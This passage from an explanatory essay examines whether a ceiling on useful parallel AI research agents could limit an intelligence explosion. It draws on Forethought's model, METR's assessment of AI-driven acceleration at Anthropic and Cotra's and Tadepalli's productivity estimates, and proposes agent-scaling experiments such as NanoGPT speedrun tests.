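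These replies are strongest for the first few years after automation. They give little support to forecasts in which the number of researchers keeps growing indefinitely, because a single increase in the limit on parallel work can't keep up with that growth, and judgment would have to improve just as fast.

### How other forecasts count workers

The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls the quality of a researcher's judgment "research taste". The scenario's estimates show how much can depend on it. According to Forethought, the estimated speed-up is fivefold for AI that matches the best human programmers and 417-fold for AI that matches the best human researchers. The AI workforce that Forethought itself considers is about as numerous and as fast as the scenario's AI researchers, but probably closer in ability to its AI programmers. Nearly all of the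 difference between the two speed-ups therefore comes from ability rather than numbers, and a ceiling on the number of workers wouldn't remove it. The difference depends on the assumption that better judgment speeds up progress that much, which is as hard to test as the ceiling.

Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approach the question from the opposite direction with their "slow corporation" thought experiment. In Forethought's version, the leading AI laboratories have a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking a thirtieth as fast. Readers who believe this would greatly slow progress have a reason to expect a large speed-up from the reverse change. Forethought's formula gives the same factor, about 15, for the slowdown and the speed-up.

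This symmetry fails once a laboratory reaches its ceiling, because adding researchers then does nothing, even though removing them from a laboratory below its ceiling slows it down. A company with 3,000 researchers might be badly hurt by losing 2,900 of them and still have no good use for another 87,000. The thought experiment is better evidence about thinking speed than about headcount, since a faster worker doesn't have to share the task with anyone.

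Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model software and hardware research together, with advances in one helping the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation in both fields could in principle start an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. It gives conditions under which the amount of automated research labour grows to infinity in finite time. No real quantity can do that, so the result is best read as a test of whether growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. The parallelization ceiling could be what stops it, long before any physical limit does.

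Trammell says that the models economists and AI forecasters use have so far not included parallelization technology. Chan and colleagues accept the point in their supplement. They note that the standard equations imply infinite progress from infinite labour, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence. They also note that economists have tested these equations only at growth rates of a few percent a year.

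### Too many researchers or too few computers

The limit on parallel work is easy to confuse with a shortage of computing power, because in both cases adding researchers stops helping. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 agents and enough GPUs to run 100 experiments at a time. If the agents have 1,000 different experiments to run, most of the experiments have to wait, and buying more GPUs solves the problem. If the agents have only 100 different ideas, more GPUs won't help, and the laboratory needs more varied agents or a better way of dividing the search.

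Forethought accounts for scarce computing power through α in its formula, and assumes that extra thinking can always partly make up for it, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. With α at 0.5, a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power would progress 68 percent more slowly. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to be only 40 percent slower, which suggests that computing power matters less than Forethought assumes, though they were giving opinions about a situation none of them had experienced.

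Useful experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do, because small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at large scale, but researchers already predict a good deal from very small ones.

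Training a new model can also take three months or more, and adding agents or GPUs may not shorten that much. If a laboratory releases a new generation every six months and spends three of them on training, making all the other work instantaneous would only double the pace. The laboratory could avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by shortening each run with more efficient methods. In one variant of its forecasting model, Forethought uses some of the software gains to shorten training runs, and its main conclusion stays the same.

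### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best recent measurement of AI-assisted research comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

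The main evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

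Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and through training with more computing power, so if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made software progress two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. New improvements have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, which brings the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

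Cotra stresses that this is like each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world, rather than each having a team of ten. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

That last claim contradicts the usual equation. Matching the same staff working ten times as fast would take 46 times as many researchers if λ is 0.6, and 100,000 times as many if λ is 0.2. The second figure is impossible in practice but still finite. If no number of people would have been enough, human research must have a ceiling of the kind Trammell describes, at less than ten times its present effective speed. Most people who have managed a large team would probably find Cotra's view more believable than the equation.

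AI agents may have a higher ceiling than people, but METR's estimate doesn't show how much higher. It measures a whole company's progress while its agents became more capable and took on more of the work, and nobody varied only the number of agents. People are also still closely involved. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI did 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

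Computing power for experiments may also have grown. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If software progress doubled while computing power for experiments stayed the same, labour must have become 3.5 times as productive. If computing power also doubled, labour need only have become twice as productive. Any estimate of the return to parallel agents would be uncertain for the same reason.

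METR looked for signs that the acceleration was about to stop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that it saw no strong diminishing returns. This is some evidence that Anthropic isn't yet close to a ceiling, though much of the supporting detail is secret. It is much weaker evidence about a laboratory with millions of AI researchers, where Trammell expects the ceiling to matter most.

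### Experiments that could find the ceiling

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Every group would start from the same program, so the increasing difficulty of finding improvements wouldn't distort the comparison between groups.

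The experiment would have to cover a wide range of group sizes. The table shows possible results if λ is 0.6, with and without a ceiling at 100 agents.

| Agents | Progress without a ceiling | Progress with a ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 251 | 16 |

Researchers couldn't distinguish between these with a test of up to 100 agents. The drop in Wang and colleagues' scores between 64 and 100 agents might be an early sign of a ceiling, but it is based on very few runs. One test with 10,000 agents could cost millions of dollars, as the Navier–Stokes run did, and luck affects the results enough that researchers would want several.

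Each agent would also need the same access to GPUs whatever the group's size, because a shortage of computing power would otherwise look like a ceiling. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with better coordination tools and see whether extra agents stop helping at a different point. That would give the first direct estimate of how fast the ceiling can rise, which Trammell's three cases depend on.

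He also suggests a cheaper approach, which is to study the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If most of them work equally well in any order, a large group could have found them all at the same time, but if each works only after the ones before it, extra agents would have had to wait. The public record includes only the changes that worked, so it can't show how much parallel searching went into finding each one.

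Ho and Whitfill's proposal to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets would measure how much progress depends on experiments, which is α in Forethought's formula, but would provide little information about crowding. An AI laboratory could combine the two designs by varying the numbers of agents and GPUs separately. It would need only four groups, with 100 or 1,000 agents and either a fixed number of GPUs or ten times that number, to show whether the larger team was short of GPUs or useful work.

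Companies could also learn something from records they already keep. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI developers to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate the returns to research effort. But spending records alone would have the same weakness as the older data on human research, because a company tends to increase all three kinds of spending together.
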